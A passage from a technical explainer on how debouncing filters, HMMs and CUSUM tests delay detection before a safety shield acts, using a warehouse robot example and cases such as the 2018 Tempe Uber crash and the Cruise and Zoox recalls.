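If the correction is learned from labelled sequences, as in Temporal Dependency Modelling, the designer doesn't have to describe the error pattern by hand. However, the learned model predicts the states of one particular automaton, so changing the safety rule requires new labels and retraining. Li and colleagues also warn that some transitions may be too rare in the recordings to learn. In a safety automaton, the transition into "violation" is likely to be one of them.

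A learned monitor can instead watch the detector itself, so it is not tied to one rule. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that uses simple statistics of a detector's internal activity over several frames to predict present or imminent misses. On the nuScenes driving dataset, it identified failures better than an otherwise matched single-frame monitor. The paper presents it as a warning signal that takes little compute, for use alongside other safeguards.

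Some persistent failures will remain, and a safety guarantee can reserve part of its permitted risk for them. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) do this in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, for a robot that uses a vision-language model to recognise hazards. They allow a 10% chance of entering an unsafe region and reserve a third of that risk for settings in which the model cannot detect the hazard. For all other settings, they assume a deliberately low detection rate. This makes the guarantee more realistic, but it does not protect the robot in the settings where detection fails, and it holds only if those settings are as rare as assumed.

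Of these remedies, only adding a sensor whose errors have different causes supplies new evidence immediately. Suppose the warehouse robot also has a laser scanner with the same error rates and the same persistence, but unrelated errors. If the filter requires both sensors to fire on three frames in a row, false alarms come about every 14 minutes. The camera alone would need 20 firings in a row to match that rate. If misses are independent, it would then take 3.6 seconds to confirm a person, compared with 0.23 seconds for the two sensors. However, both sensors fire together on only 81% of the frames that contain a person, and a lasting blind spot in either one hides the person from the filter.

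*Failing to Learn* (2017), a study of car detectors, supports the idea that different checks catch different errors. It used images from a video game and looked for detections that were inconsistent over time or between two side-by-side cameras. For one detector, the check over time flagged 13,205 errors and the check between cameras flagged 8,572, with only 2,637 in common.

But a second sensor brings persistent errors of its own. Motro and Ghosh combined a camera detector with a low-resolution laser scanner that often mistook other objects for vehicles. Using both sensors raised the tracking score from 42.6 with the camera alone to 46.5, but the combination scored only 33.4 when the tracker did not track false objects.

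## How much delay does a filter add, and can a shield be built to tolerate it?

The table adds up the delays between a person stepping into the path and the warehouse robot, travelling at 2 m/s, slowing down. The figures for the image, the detector and the brakes are illustrative round numbers, and the waiting times for frames follow from the running example.

| Stage | No filter | Three firings in a row |
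|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next frame (longest case) | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Exposing and transferring the image | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Running the detector | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Waiting for further frames (average) | 6 ms | 136 ms |
| Updating the automaton and the shield | under 1 ms | under 1 ms |
| Brakes starting to act | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Total | 226 ms (45 cm) | 356 ms (71 cm) |

The filter adds an average delay of 2.6 frames, or 130 ms, during which the robot travels 26 cm. If the robot then brakes at 2 m/s², it needs another metre to stop.

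A slow detector can increase the delay the filter adds. If the detector takes 100 ms per image and must finish each image before starting the next, the frame rate drops to 10 per second. Detection then takes 50 ms longer, but the filter's wait for further frames increases from 136 ms to 272 ms.

### The shortest possible delay

Quickest change detection, a branch of statistics, can show whether a better filter would avoid most of this delay. It studies streams of observations whose distribution changes at an unknown time. A detection rule should raise an alarm soon after the change, while keeping the mean time to a false alarm above a chosen value γ. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, in 1971 Lorden became the first to study the worst case over all possible change times.

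When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible mean delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln γ / D.

*Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives this as the limit for large γ. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average amount of evidence that each observation provides once the change has happened. For a detector that only answers yes or no, with true positive rate p₁ and false positive rate p₀,

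D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

Each firing of the warehouse detector contributes ln 45, or 3.81, and each silent frame contributes −2.28. When a person is in the path, the average is 0.9 × 3.81 − 0.1 × 2.28 = 3.20 per frame. The three-in-a-row rule has a mean time to a false alarm of 127,550 frames, and the natural logarithm of that is 11.76. Dividing by 3.20 gives 3.7 frames, the same as the rule's actual mean wait. A more sophisticated filter would therefore barely reduce the delay with this detector.

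The formula only approximates the minimum delay, because it omits a correction that matters little only when γ is very large. For example, a rule that requires two firings in a row takes 2.3 frames, but the formula gives 2.5.

The results are very different for a weaker detector with a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.1. Requiring five firings in a row would give one false alarm every 1.5 hours, similar to the robot's present rate. But the filter would take 30 frames on average to confirm a person, during which the robot travels 3 metres. Each frame from this detector carries 0.75 units of evidence, which puts the benchmark at about 15 frames, so about half of the delay comes from the filter rather than the detector.

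### CUSUM

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, gets close to the benchmark with either detector. It keeps a running total, starting at 0:

1. If the detector fires, add ln(p₁/p₀). If it is silent, add ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is a negative number.
2. If the total is now below 0, set it to 0.
3. If the total has reached a threshold h, report "person in path".

E. S. Page published the test in 1954. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025, *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*). This means that no other rule has a shorter worst-case mean delay for the same mean time to a false alarm.

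Rounding the two amounts to whole numbers turns CUSUM into a small automaton like the other counters. For the warehouse detector, the ratio of 3.81 to 2.28 is close to 5 to 3, so the filter adds 5 for a firing, subtracts 3 for a silent frame and reports a person at 15. For the weaker detector, it adds 2, subtracts 1 and reports a person at 12.

| Detector | Rule | Mean time between false alarms | Mean wait for a person | Benchmark |
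|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.02 | 3 in a row | 1.8 hours | 3.7 frames | 3.7 frames |
| 0.90 and 0.02 | CUSUM, +5 and −3, threshold 15 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 frames | 3.7 frames |
| 0.60 and 0.10 | 5 in a row | 1.5 hours | 30 frames | 15 frames |
| 0.60 and 0.10 | CUSUM, +2 and −1, threshold 12 | 3.1 hours | 14 frames | 16 frames |

With the weaker detector, CUSUM halves both the delay and the number of false alarms compared with the five-in-a-row rule. That detector misses a person on 40% of frames, and the five-in-a-row rule restarts its count at every miss. CUSUM subtracts only 1 from its score for each miss, so one firing makes up for two misses. With the better detector, misses are rare enough that the two rules behave almost identically.

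CUSUM requires the detector's error rates but, unlike the HMM, doesn't require estimates of how often people arrive or how long they stay. Both methods assume that errors are independent. If false detections come in the bursts described in the previous section, the evidence per frame falls from 3.20 to about 0.5, and the benchmark delay for one false alarm every 1.8 hours rises to about 24 frames. Someone walking across the path is there for only 14 frames, so even the best possible filter would usually detect them too late.

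*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) compared real detectors with the benchmark. The detectors had to notice when a language model started making things up as it produced text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the benchmark delay was 1.3 tokens. A learned detector that accumulated evidence like CUSUM took 11 to 13 tokens, and a simple classifier that judged each token separately took 31.

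Those averages cover only the cases each detector caught, which were fewer than a third. When Itkin also counted the missed cases, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. A warehouse test that timed only the people a filter confirmed would understate the filter's delay in the same way.

Most of the learned detector's advantage came from classifying individual tokens better. A more flexible classifier with no memory took only 18 tokens. A standard CUSUM was slowest, at 41 tokens, because it used a poor statistical model of the observations. For the warehouse robot, a better detector or more accurate error rates might therefore reduce the delay more than a more elaborate filter would.

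### Shields that work with old information

Some delay will remain, so the shield has to allow for it. An ordinary shield chooses actions that are safe in the current state, but delayed inputs describe an earlier one. *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure* (Chen, Fränzle and colleagues, 2020) names computer vision as one source of such delays and develops the method that Cano Córdoba and colleagues later used to build delay-resilient shields.

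Suppose every input arrives δ steps late. The shield then has the state from δ steps ago and a queue of the δ actions chosen since. It does not have the environment's moves during that time, so the present state could be any of several. The shield can allow only an action that is safe in all of them.

A designer could treat each combination of a state and a queue as one large state and solve the resulting game in the usual way. But the number of queues grows exponentially with the delay. With three possible actions, there are 27 queues for a delay of three steps and 59,049 for a delay of ten. The incremental algorithm keeps the game smaller by increasing the delay one step at a time:

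1. Solve the ordinary game without delay, which gives the allowed actions in every state.
2. For a delay of one step, take each state together with each action that could be in the queue. List every state that the environment could produce next. Allow a new action only if the solution without delay allows it in all of those states.
3. If no action is left, forbid the earlier choices that lead to this position.
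4. Repeat for a delay of two steps, using the solution for one step, and continue up to δ.

If a state is unsafe with a short delay, it is also unsafe with a longer one, so the algorithm can remove it before the next round. Chen and colleagues tested this on a game in which a robot must avoid a child in a small room with obstacles. For a delay of three, their algorithm took 0.25 seconds, compared with 1,059 seconds for the same solver on the expanded game. It also proved that the robot could always avoid the child with a delay of two but not with a delay of three, so for some tasks no shield can guarantee safety once the delay is too long.

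A delay-resilient shield doesn't know the exact present state when it has to replace an unsafe action, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues give every state a score and choose the safe action with the highest average score over the possible states. One score, robustness, is the smallest number of steps to an unsafe state. Another, controllability, is the longest delay with which the state would still be safe. The two scores usually led to the same action.

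They tested the shields on a larger grid, where a robot collected treasures while a child chased it, moving partly at random. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) added a shield that gives the robot a list of allowed actions before it chooses. The table shows averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps. The correcting shield is the one that used the robustness score.

| Delay in steps | Correcting shield: treasures | Correcting shield: interventions | Listing shield: treasures | Listing shield: interventions |
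|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 | 50.1 | 117.4 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 | 36.0 | 150.4 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 | 34.6 | 160.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 | 30.2 | 182.2 |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected about 40% fewer treasures under either shield, because it had to keep farther from where the child was last observed. At least half of the loss came from the first step of delay. Eliminating a short delay may therefore help more than shortening a long one by the same amount.

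The researchers also used the shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, with half-second steps. In one scenario, a car approached pedestrians at a crosswalk. The car was not allowed to exceed 2 m/s within 5 metres of a pedestrian ahead of it, and pedestrians in the model could move up to a metre per step in any direction. The longer the delay, the earlier the shield braked. In another scenario, the shield had to prevent a collision with a second car at an intersection. It again intervened earlier with longer delays, and it switched on and off repeatedly because the other car seldom took the worst possible action.

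The car never broke either rule in these tests. It occasionally reached a state where the shield had no safe action, because the model rounded positions and speeds. The guarantee holds only within the model, and Cano Córdoba notes that the shield's behaviour is undefined outside it.

Computing the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds without delay and 9, 34 and 119 seconds for delays of one, two and three steps. Three steps last 1.5 seconds in the simulator but only 150 ms for a warehouse robot that runs one step per frame. A designer could use longer steps in the game but would then have to round every delay up to a whole step.

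Another option in the thesis is to store only the most recent actions in the queue, which requires much less computation for long delays. But if the delay is δ steps and the shield stores only μ actions, any state it accepts must be at least δ − μ + 1 steps from losing control, so the robot has to keep a larger distance.

The warehouse robot's rule would also have to change. If the shield's information is several frames old, someone could always have entered the path since then, so the shield would never allow full speed. As with a rule about actual speed, the designer has to include the person's distance in the rule, for example "never move fast within 2 metres of a person", which is the form the crosswalk rule takes.

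### Does the guarantee cover a filter?

An engineer can measure the longest time that exposure, detector inference and braking each take. In the example, these stages and the wait for the next frame together take at most 220 ms, so a shield built for a five-frame delay would cover them.

The delay can vary, as long as it has an upper bound. Chen and colleagues prove that if information arrives with time stamps and at most δ steps late, the controller can win exactly the games it can win with a constant delay of δ. It can store early information until it is δ steps old. A shield can therefore be designed for the maximum delay.

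Confirmation delay has no maximum. Huang and Veeravalli measure delay by its latency, the smallest number of steps for which the chance of a delay at least that long is no more than a chosen value. The table gives a similar measure for the three-in-a-row rule when a person stays in the path, the number of frames until the chance that the filter has still not reported the person falls below each value. The last column uses the persistent misses from the previous section, with the same persistence of 0.8.

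| Chance that the person is still unconfirmed | Independent misses | Persistent misses |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 100 | 9 frames (0.9 m) | 17 frames (1.7 m) |
| below 1 in 1,000 | 13 frames (1.3 m) | 28 frames (2.8 m) |
| below 1 in a million | 24 frames (2.4 m) | 61 frames (6.1 m) |

These values are hard to guess from the mean of 3.7 frames. If the designer builds the shield for a confirmation delay of ten frames and misses are independent, 0.5% of people are still unconfirmed after ten frames. In the HMM's example, where an empty aisle stays empty for 50 seconds on average, about 550 people enter in an eight-hour shift. If they all stayed long enough, the filter would take longer than ten frames to confirm about three of them. A limit of 24 frames would be exceeded about once in 1,900 shifts with independent misses, but about once per shift with persistent ones.

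A longer delay limit also makes the robot more cautious. For every frame of delay, the robot travels 10 cm and a person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers another 7 cm. The shield must therefore add as much as 1.7 metres to its safety distance for a limit of ten frames, and about 4 metres for 24 frames. In a narrow aisle with frequent traffic, the robot might rarely be allowed to drive fast.

Missed detections also differ from late messages in a more basic way, because the shield cannot detect them. Chen and colleagues extend their result to lost messages, provided that the number lost in a row has a limit. Their controller detects a missing message from the time stamps and continues with actions planned from older information. This would work for frames that the camera drops. But when the detector misses a person, the shield receives an ordinary report of "no person", so nothing triggers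 a switch to the older plan.

A fixed-lag smoother would give the shield information with a known delay, but that information could still be wrong, and the proof assumes that delayed information is correct.

To close the gap, the designer has to assume that everyone who enters the path stays for at least δ frames, and that the filter reports them within δ frames and continues until they leave. For the three-in-a-row counter, this means the detector must fire three times in a row within the first δ frames of every visit, and afterwards never miss enough frames in a row to switch the report off.

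Anyone who entered the path more than δ frames ago would then have caused a report, and the designer could add δ to the delay from the other stages. False detections would still slow the robot unnecessarily but would not make it break a rule against driving fast.

If the detector's errors are random, no δ can guarantee that this assumption holds, so the shield's guarantee becomes probabilistic, as with a belief-based shield. The designer has to choose an acceptable failure rate, find the δ that achieves it under realistic error patterns, and check whether the robot can still work with the resulting safety distance.

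Measurement outages need a separate limit. Cline and colleagues' fault monitor can suspend new fault reports when measurements have been missing for too long. This avoids false alarms but can delay detection until the connection returns, and in their tests, outages of tens of samples delayed it substantially. A shield should instead slow the robot once its information is more than δ frames old.

The assumption that everyone stays for at least δ frames is the hardest to justify, because it depends on how people move, not on the detector's quality. If someone leaves before the filter confirms them, the filter never reports them. Statisticians therefore use a different criterion for changes that end. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) explains that the usual measures of delay have little meaning when a rule can miss the change, and suggests maximising the probability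 of detection within a set time. In *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017), an alarm after that time counts as a miss.

*Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) describes requirements of this kind in aircraft navigation, which set a maximum time to alert, a maximum probability of a missed detection and a maximum probability of a false alarm over a given period. If the warehouse robot had a time limit of five frames, the relevant measure of the three-in-a-row rule would be its one-in-eight chance of missing a five-frame event, which can't be inferred from its mean delay of 3.7 frames.

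## When does filtering hide a brief event that matters for safety?

A filter can miss a person who leaves before it confirms the detection. It can also miss a lasting hazard that appears on camera only briefly, fill in a real but short gap in detections, or change the order in which the automaton reads two events.

| What happens in the aisle | What the automaton can read |
|---|---|
| Someone is in the path for two frames | Nobody was there |
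| Someone steps into the path, and a pallet hides them after two frames | Nobody is there |
| One person leaves, and another enters four frames later | One person stayed the whole time |
| A person enters, and then a gate closes | The gate closed, and then a person entered |

### Events that end before the filter confirms them

The frame count affects the chance of confirming a short event, but whether a miss matters depends on the rule. Suppose the rule is "never move fast while a person is in the path", and a person is in the path for two frames, or 100 ms. The robot travels 20 cm in that time, so missing the person causes no harm unless the robot was already that close. Reacting immediately would also have changed little, because braking at 2 m/s² for 100 ms slows the robot by only 0.2 m/s.

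The same miss is much more serious under the rule that keeps the robot slow until an operator has checked the area and reset it. Such a rule exists partly because someone who has just darted across may still be beside the aisle or about to come back. Two frames of presence should be enough to require a check, but the filter removes them, and they are the only evidence that a check is needed. The same applies to "contact made", because an injured person may still be there.

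### Hazards that outlast the view of them

Suppose a worker steps into the path 4 metres ahead of the robot and, after two frames, crouches behind a pallet. The camera can no longer see the worker, so the three-in-a-row counter goes back to 0 even though "person in path" is still true.

The HMM does little better. Its belief reaches 0.69 on the second detection, then falls to 0.18, 0.02 and 0.002 over the next three frames. The filter treats each frame without a detection as strong evidence that the worker has left, because the detector normally misses only 10% of people. But the detector detects nothing just as often for a hidden person as for an empty path, so these frames should leave the odds unchanged. If the filter skipped them, as it skips dropped frames, the belief would still be 0.47 a second later.

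The early glimpse is valuable because the robot was still far enough away to stop when the worker first appeared. With the delays in the previous section, the robot needs about 1.7 metres to stop once a person becomes visible. If the worker stands up again when the robot is a metre away, the robot cannot stop in time with or without a filter.

In 2025, the robotaxi company Zoox had to correct a related fault in the software on 270 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, explains that a vehicle that was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 m/s could pull away while no longer detecting a person lying right beside it. Earlier in the month of the filing, an e-scooter rider had hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fallen next to it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. The filing attributes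 the fault to a loss of detection close to the vehicle and does not mention a frame count. Changing the filter's length would not have solved the problem, because the person was still there after the detections stopped.

### Gaps that the off-delay fills in

The filter hides short absences as well as short presences, because it delays switching in both directions. With a switch-off delay of K_off = 5, it reports one unbroken presence if a second person follows four frames behind the first, a gap of about 28 cm at walking pace. This doesn't affect a rule about moving fast while the path is occupied, but it does affect a rule that every person who enters must swipe a badge, because one swipe appears to cover both people.

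A delay in switching a proposition off can make the robot too cautious or not cautious enough, depending on how the designer words the proposition. An off-delay on "person in path" keeps the robot slow for longer than necessary, while the same delay on "path clear" lets it drive fast for too long. Suppose an operator has to hold down a button for the robot to move, and the designer adds an off-delay of five frames, or a fifth of a second, to "button held" because the contacts bounce. If the operator lets go in alarm and grips the button again within that time, the automaton never reads the release.

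Filling in gaps also protects a system from missed detections, up to a limit. *The missing link* calculates that limit for the stopped-vehicle scenario mentioned earlier, in which a tracker drops a vehicle after nine consecutive misses and five more lead to a crash. The detector processes ten lidar scans per second, so the tracker preserves the vehicle's position through almost a second of misses, and the car continues to brake. When the tracker drops the vehicle, the road ahead appears clear and the car may speed up. In the worst case, this happens 19.65 metres from the stopped vehicle, the car accelerates at 3.02 m/s², and 0.48 seconds without braking is enough to make the crash unavoidable. That rounds up to five frames, which gives 14 misses in total.

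The paper's risk estimate covers an approach of up to 55 frames and counts any 14 misses as dangerous, even if they are not consecutive. This is cautious because a few detections between misses can let the tracker keep tracking the vehicle. The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of ordinary scenes and 4.5% of crowded ones. Allowing for sampling error raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. At the higher rates, the chance of at least 14 misses was about one in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and one in 490 for crowded ones.

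Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of the estimated risk despite their lower measured miss rate, because the test had only 67 images of them and the estimate needed a large allowance for error. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, which the paper describes as unrealistic for unusual-looking cars. If the detector misses such a car on every frame, the tracker only delays the moment when braking stops.

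*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* uses the scenario to test a monitor that predicts, from weather, lighting and image quality, when a camera detector is unreliable. The monitor caught none of the dangerous misses in the test, so they remained in about 0.5% of images. A neural-network monitor left them in 0.09% of images but gave a needless warning on 77%. The test scored each image separately, so it cannot show whether either monitor would raise an alarm before 14 misses accumulated.

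A tracker that drops an object can also cause a delay when the object reappears. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated cars whose lidar temporarily lost the vehicle in front. If the loss lasted more than 0.4 seconds in highway traffic, the emergency braking controller treated the returning vehicle as new and restarted its estimate of the danger. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision, compared with none of the highway runs with normal perception.

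### Events read in the wrong order

Each proposition usually has its own filter. A designer might require five frames from a noisy person detector but only two from a more reliable gate sensor. Even if each setting is sensible for its own sensor, the combined filtered outputs can form a sequence of events that did not happen.

Suppose the aisle has a gate that keeps people out while the robot drives fast, and the rule is "the gate must not close while a person is in the path". A person enters at frame 1 and the gate closes at frame 3. Even if neither sensor makes an error, the automaton reads the following:

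| Frame | What is true | What the automaton reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person in path, gate open | No person, gate open |
| 2 | Person in path, gate open | No person, gate open |
| 3 | Person in path, gate closed | No person, gate open |
| 4 | Person in path, gate closed | No person, gate closed |
| 5 | Person in path, gate closed | Person in path, gate closed |

The gate broke the rule at frame 3, but the filtered trace shows a sequence that never happened. In it, the gate closes on an empty path at frame 4, which is allowed, and a person then appears behind the closed gate. By frame 5 both propositions have the right values, so a test of each filter's final output would pass.

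The consequences depend on what the automaton does next. If it allows full speed once the gate has closed on an empty path, it does so from frame 4 until the filter reports the person. With a true positive rate of 0.90, the detector takes 6.9 frames on average to fire five times in a row, so the robot may drive fast for about three frames, or 30 cm. A designer might also reason that nobody can enter through a closed gate, and have the automaton ignore the person detector until the gate opens. The robot could then drive at full speed with someone shut inside.

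More generally, let the first event need K₁ frames to confirm and the second need K₂, and let the second happen g frames after the first. Without detection errors, the automaton reads the second event first whenever

g < K₁ − K₂.

In the example, g is 2 and K₁ − K₂ is 3. If the gate closed at frame 4 instead, the filters would report both events on the same frame and the automaton would have no information about their order.

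Requiring the same number of frames for both filters removes the fixed difference in delay but not the random one. If both require five frames and the gate sensor makes no errors, the automaton reads the gate closing at frame 7, but missed detections still have a 29% chance of delaying confirmation of the person beyond that frame. If both require three frames, the chance is about one in eight. To avoid swapping the order of events, the system would have to recover when each event began as well as when its filter confirmed it.

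### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it suppressed braking for one second in case the detection was a false alarm.

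The timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Time before impact | Speed | Classification | System's prediction or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | First detection, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Other | New, stationary object |
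| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | New, stationary object |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Other | Partly in the path; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the path; emergency, suppression begins |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | Suppression ends; warning sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
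| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car was already slowing a little during the suppressed second because its route included a right turn ahead.

Uber's system defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. The one-second pause gave the system time to check the hazard and find another path, and gave the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. Uber told investigators that it added the pause because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

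After the pause, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within the same limits. An emergency was by definition a situation those limits could not resolve, so the system could brake hard only if the danger had eased during the pause. It was designed not to use maximum braking just to make a crash less severe.

Removing the pause alone would probably not have prevented the collision. With a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, the deceleration would have risen from 0 to 5 m/s² during the first second, slowing the car by only about 2.5 m/s (5.6 mph). Braking this way for the full 1.2 seconds would have reduced its speed from 43 to about 35 mph.

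The braking limits mattered more. Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in about 21 metres at that rate. If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to act, the car would have hit her at around 15 mph instead of 39.

Volvo's emergency braking system, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving, had no such pause. Volvo simulated it with 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. The system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's system recognised the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 variations, because the slower car gave her time to move out of its path, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal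 sensors, so these results are probably too favourable. Still, they suggest that a one-second pause could be decisive in a system that can otherwise brake hard.

NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by a mobile phone as the probable cause, not the pause. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It wrote that briefly suppressing a planned action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in an experimental system, but that doing so reduced safety, particularly when combined with the decision not to use hard braking to make a crash less severe.

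The system lost far more time before the pause began. Its sensors had detected the woman 4.4 seconds before it recognised an emergency. Whenever an object's classification changed, the system discarded the object's tracking history and calculated a new path without it. It also treated anything classified as "other" as stationary. As a result, it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. The three-in-a-row counter has a similar weakness, because one miss erases all the firings before it. In Tempe, a change of label erased the history even while the sensors continued to detect her.

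NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes later Uber software that retained the tracking history, removed the pause, allowed a jerk of up to 20 m/s³ and could brake hard to make a crash less severe. When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through this software, it correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Because the software changed several things at once, this result does not show how much each change helped. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, so this is weak evidence for faster roads.

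Uber's one-second pause differs from a filter in front of a safety automaton because it delayed the system's action after the system had recognised the danger. An automaton connected to the system could have received "collision imminent" at the start of the pause and warned the operator at once. If a debouncing filter had caused the delay, the automaton would have received "no danger" for the whole second. Either delay reduces the time left for braking, and a fixed delay takes the largest share of that time when a hazard appears late.

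### Later cases of late and needless braking

Lost tracking also had severe consequences in a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs it from reports commissioned by Cruise, the robotaxi's operator. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi lost track of her two seconds before hitting her, and tracked her only intermittently after that.

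The pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, about 6.6 metres ahead. Braking at that moment would have avoided contact. The robotaxi sent its braking command 0.53 seconds later, after travelling more than 4 metres, and hit her at 18.6 mph. It braked because it detected that something occupied the space ahead, although it was not reliably tracking a pedestrian there. As in Tempe, the less specific proposition that the space was occupied would have been more useful than the object's class.

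The robotaxi then stopped, wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and started to pull over about a twentieth of a second later. It dragged the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath, about 6 metres. A side camera had her lower legs in view the whole time, but the system detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. Koopman argues that the robotaxi had enough recent evidence of a struck pedestrian to require a remote operator's approval before moving again. Such a requirement would have worked like the warehouse robot's reset rule. According to NHTSA, Cruise later recalled the software in 950 vehicles because it could make them pull over after a collision when they should have stayed still.

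Neither account gives a required number of frames as a cause, so this case is evidence about lost tracking and not directly about confirmation delay. Ganiuly and colleagues tested a confirmation rule in simulations of automatic braking. Requiring an obstacle to be present for three consecutive frames reduced needless emergency braking by 63.7%. In 72.6% of the runs where a false obstacle had triggered emergency braking, that obstacle lasted less than 0.3 seconds. However, they do not separately report how much the rule delayed braking for real obstacles.

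Removing the delay is also risky, because needless braking can injure people. NHTSA examined hard braking by Zoox vehicles and found that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, three of which caused injuries. Zoox issued a recall in March 2025 because its software could brake unnecessarily hard, two months before its recall for losing track of people beside the vehicle.

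## Which designs react to brief events without acting on every false detection?

The three-in-a-row counter requires the same three firings before the robot slows down, before it stops, and before an operator has to check the aisle. A designer can separate these decisions by using different standards for switching a proposition on and off, having the robot respond in stages, giving the shield a measure of uncertainty instead of a truth value, or writing the tolerance for errors into the safety rule.

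### Fast in the dangerous direction, slow in the other

Under the rule without memory, the designer can use hysteresis that switches "person in path" on at the first detection and off only after several frames without one. The robot then reacts to every event that the detector picks up in at least one frame, but it also slows down needlessly about every 2.5 seconds in an empty aisle.

The table shows how the number of silent frames affects the robot. "Persistent errors" are the bursts described earlier, in which a false detection or a miss continues into the next frame with probability 0.8.

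| Silent frames needed | Fast driving in an empty aisle, independent errors | Wrongly released towards a person, independent errors | Fast driving in an empty aisle, persistent errors | Wrongly released towards a person, persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% of frames | every 56 seconds | 97% of frames | every 4 seconds |
| 5 | 90% | every 1.5 hours | 96% | every 6 seconds |
| 30 | 55% | effectively never | 87% | every 27 minutes |

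Persistent misses require a much longer off-delay, but a long off-delay causes fewer slowdowns when false detections come in bursts, because five in a row cause only one slowdown, while five scattered ones cause five.

Propositions that grant permission, such as "path clear" and "button held", should instead switch on slowly and off at once. If an engineer applies the same fast-on, slow-off filter to every input, the system will grant these permissions too early and withdraw them too late.

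Some propositions permit an action under one rule and signal danger under another. "Gate closed" permits the robot to drive fast, so it should switch on slowly. But if another rule forbids the gate from closing while a person is in the path, closing is dangerous and the automaton should register it at once. No single filter suits both rules. The designer can instead define two propositions, using "gate certainly closed" for the speed rule and "gate possibly closed" for the person rule, so that each is used where its errors are harmless.

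Industrial laser scanners have a similar asymmetry. Keyence's *Specs Safety Laser Scanner SZ series* lists a response time of 60 milliseconds (two scans) to 480 milliseconds (16 scans) to switch the output off, and another 125 milliseconds to switch it back on. In SICK's *Operating instructions microScan3 Safety laser scanner* (2016), the user can choose whether restart happens immediately, after the area has been clear for a set time, or only after an operator presses a button.

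A scanner can guard an entrance with a vertical plane of laser beams, but a person crosses the plane in a moment, and the scanner cannot detect them once they are behind it. SICK tells users to require two detections in a row there, because with a higher number a person might pass through unnoticed. However, a higher number prevents shutdowns caused by insects and welding sparks, according to a scanner manual on ManualsHive.

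The warehouse camera makes too many errors for this arrangement to work. If two consecutive detections triggered an alarm that an operator had to reset, the operator would still have to respond to more than 180 false alarms a shift.

### Slowing down first and stopping later

A graded response slows the robot from 2 to 1 m/s at the first detection and stops it after three in a row. At 1 m/s, the robot covers 13 cm on average while waiting for confirmation, half as far as it would at 2 m/s.

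That calculation assumes that the speed changes instantly. With the brakes assumed earlier, the robot has hardly slowed when the third firing arrives, but its brakes are already on, so the stop continues the slowdown. If confirmation comes within half a second of the first firing, as it does 99.7% of the time with independent misses, the robot stops where it would have stopped without any filter. It needs 1.45 metres instead of 1.71, so the graded response removes the 26 cm that the filter had added. For this to work, the slow command has to stay in force through an occasional frame without a firing.

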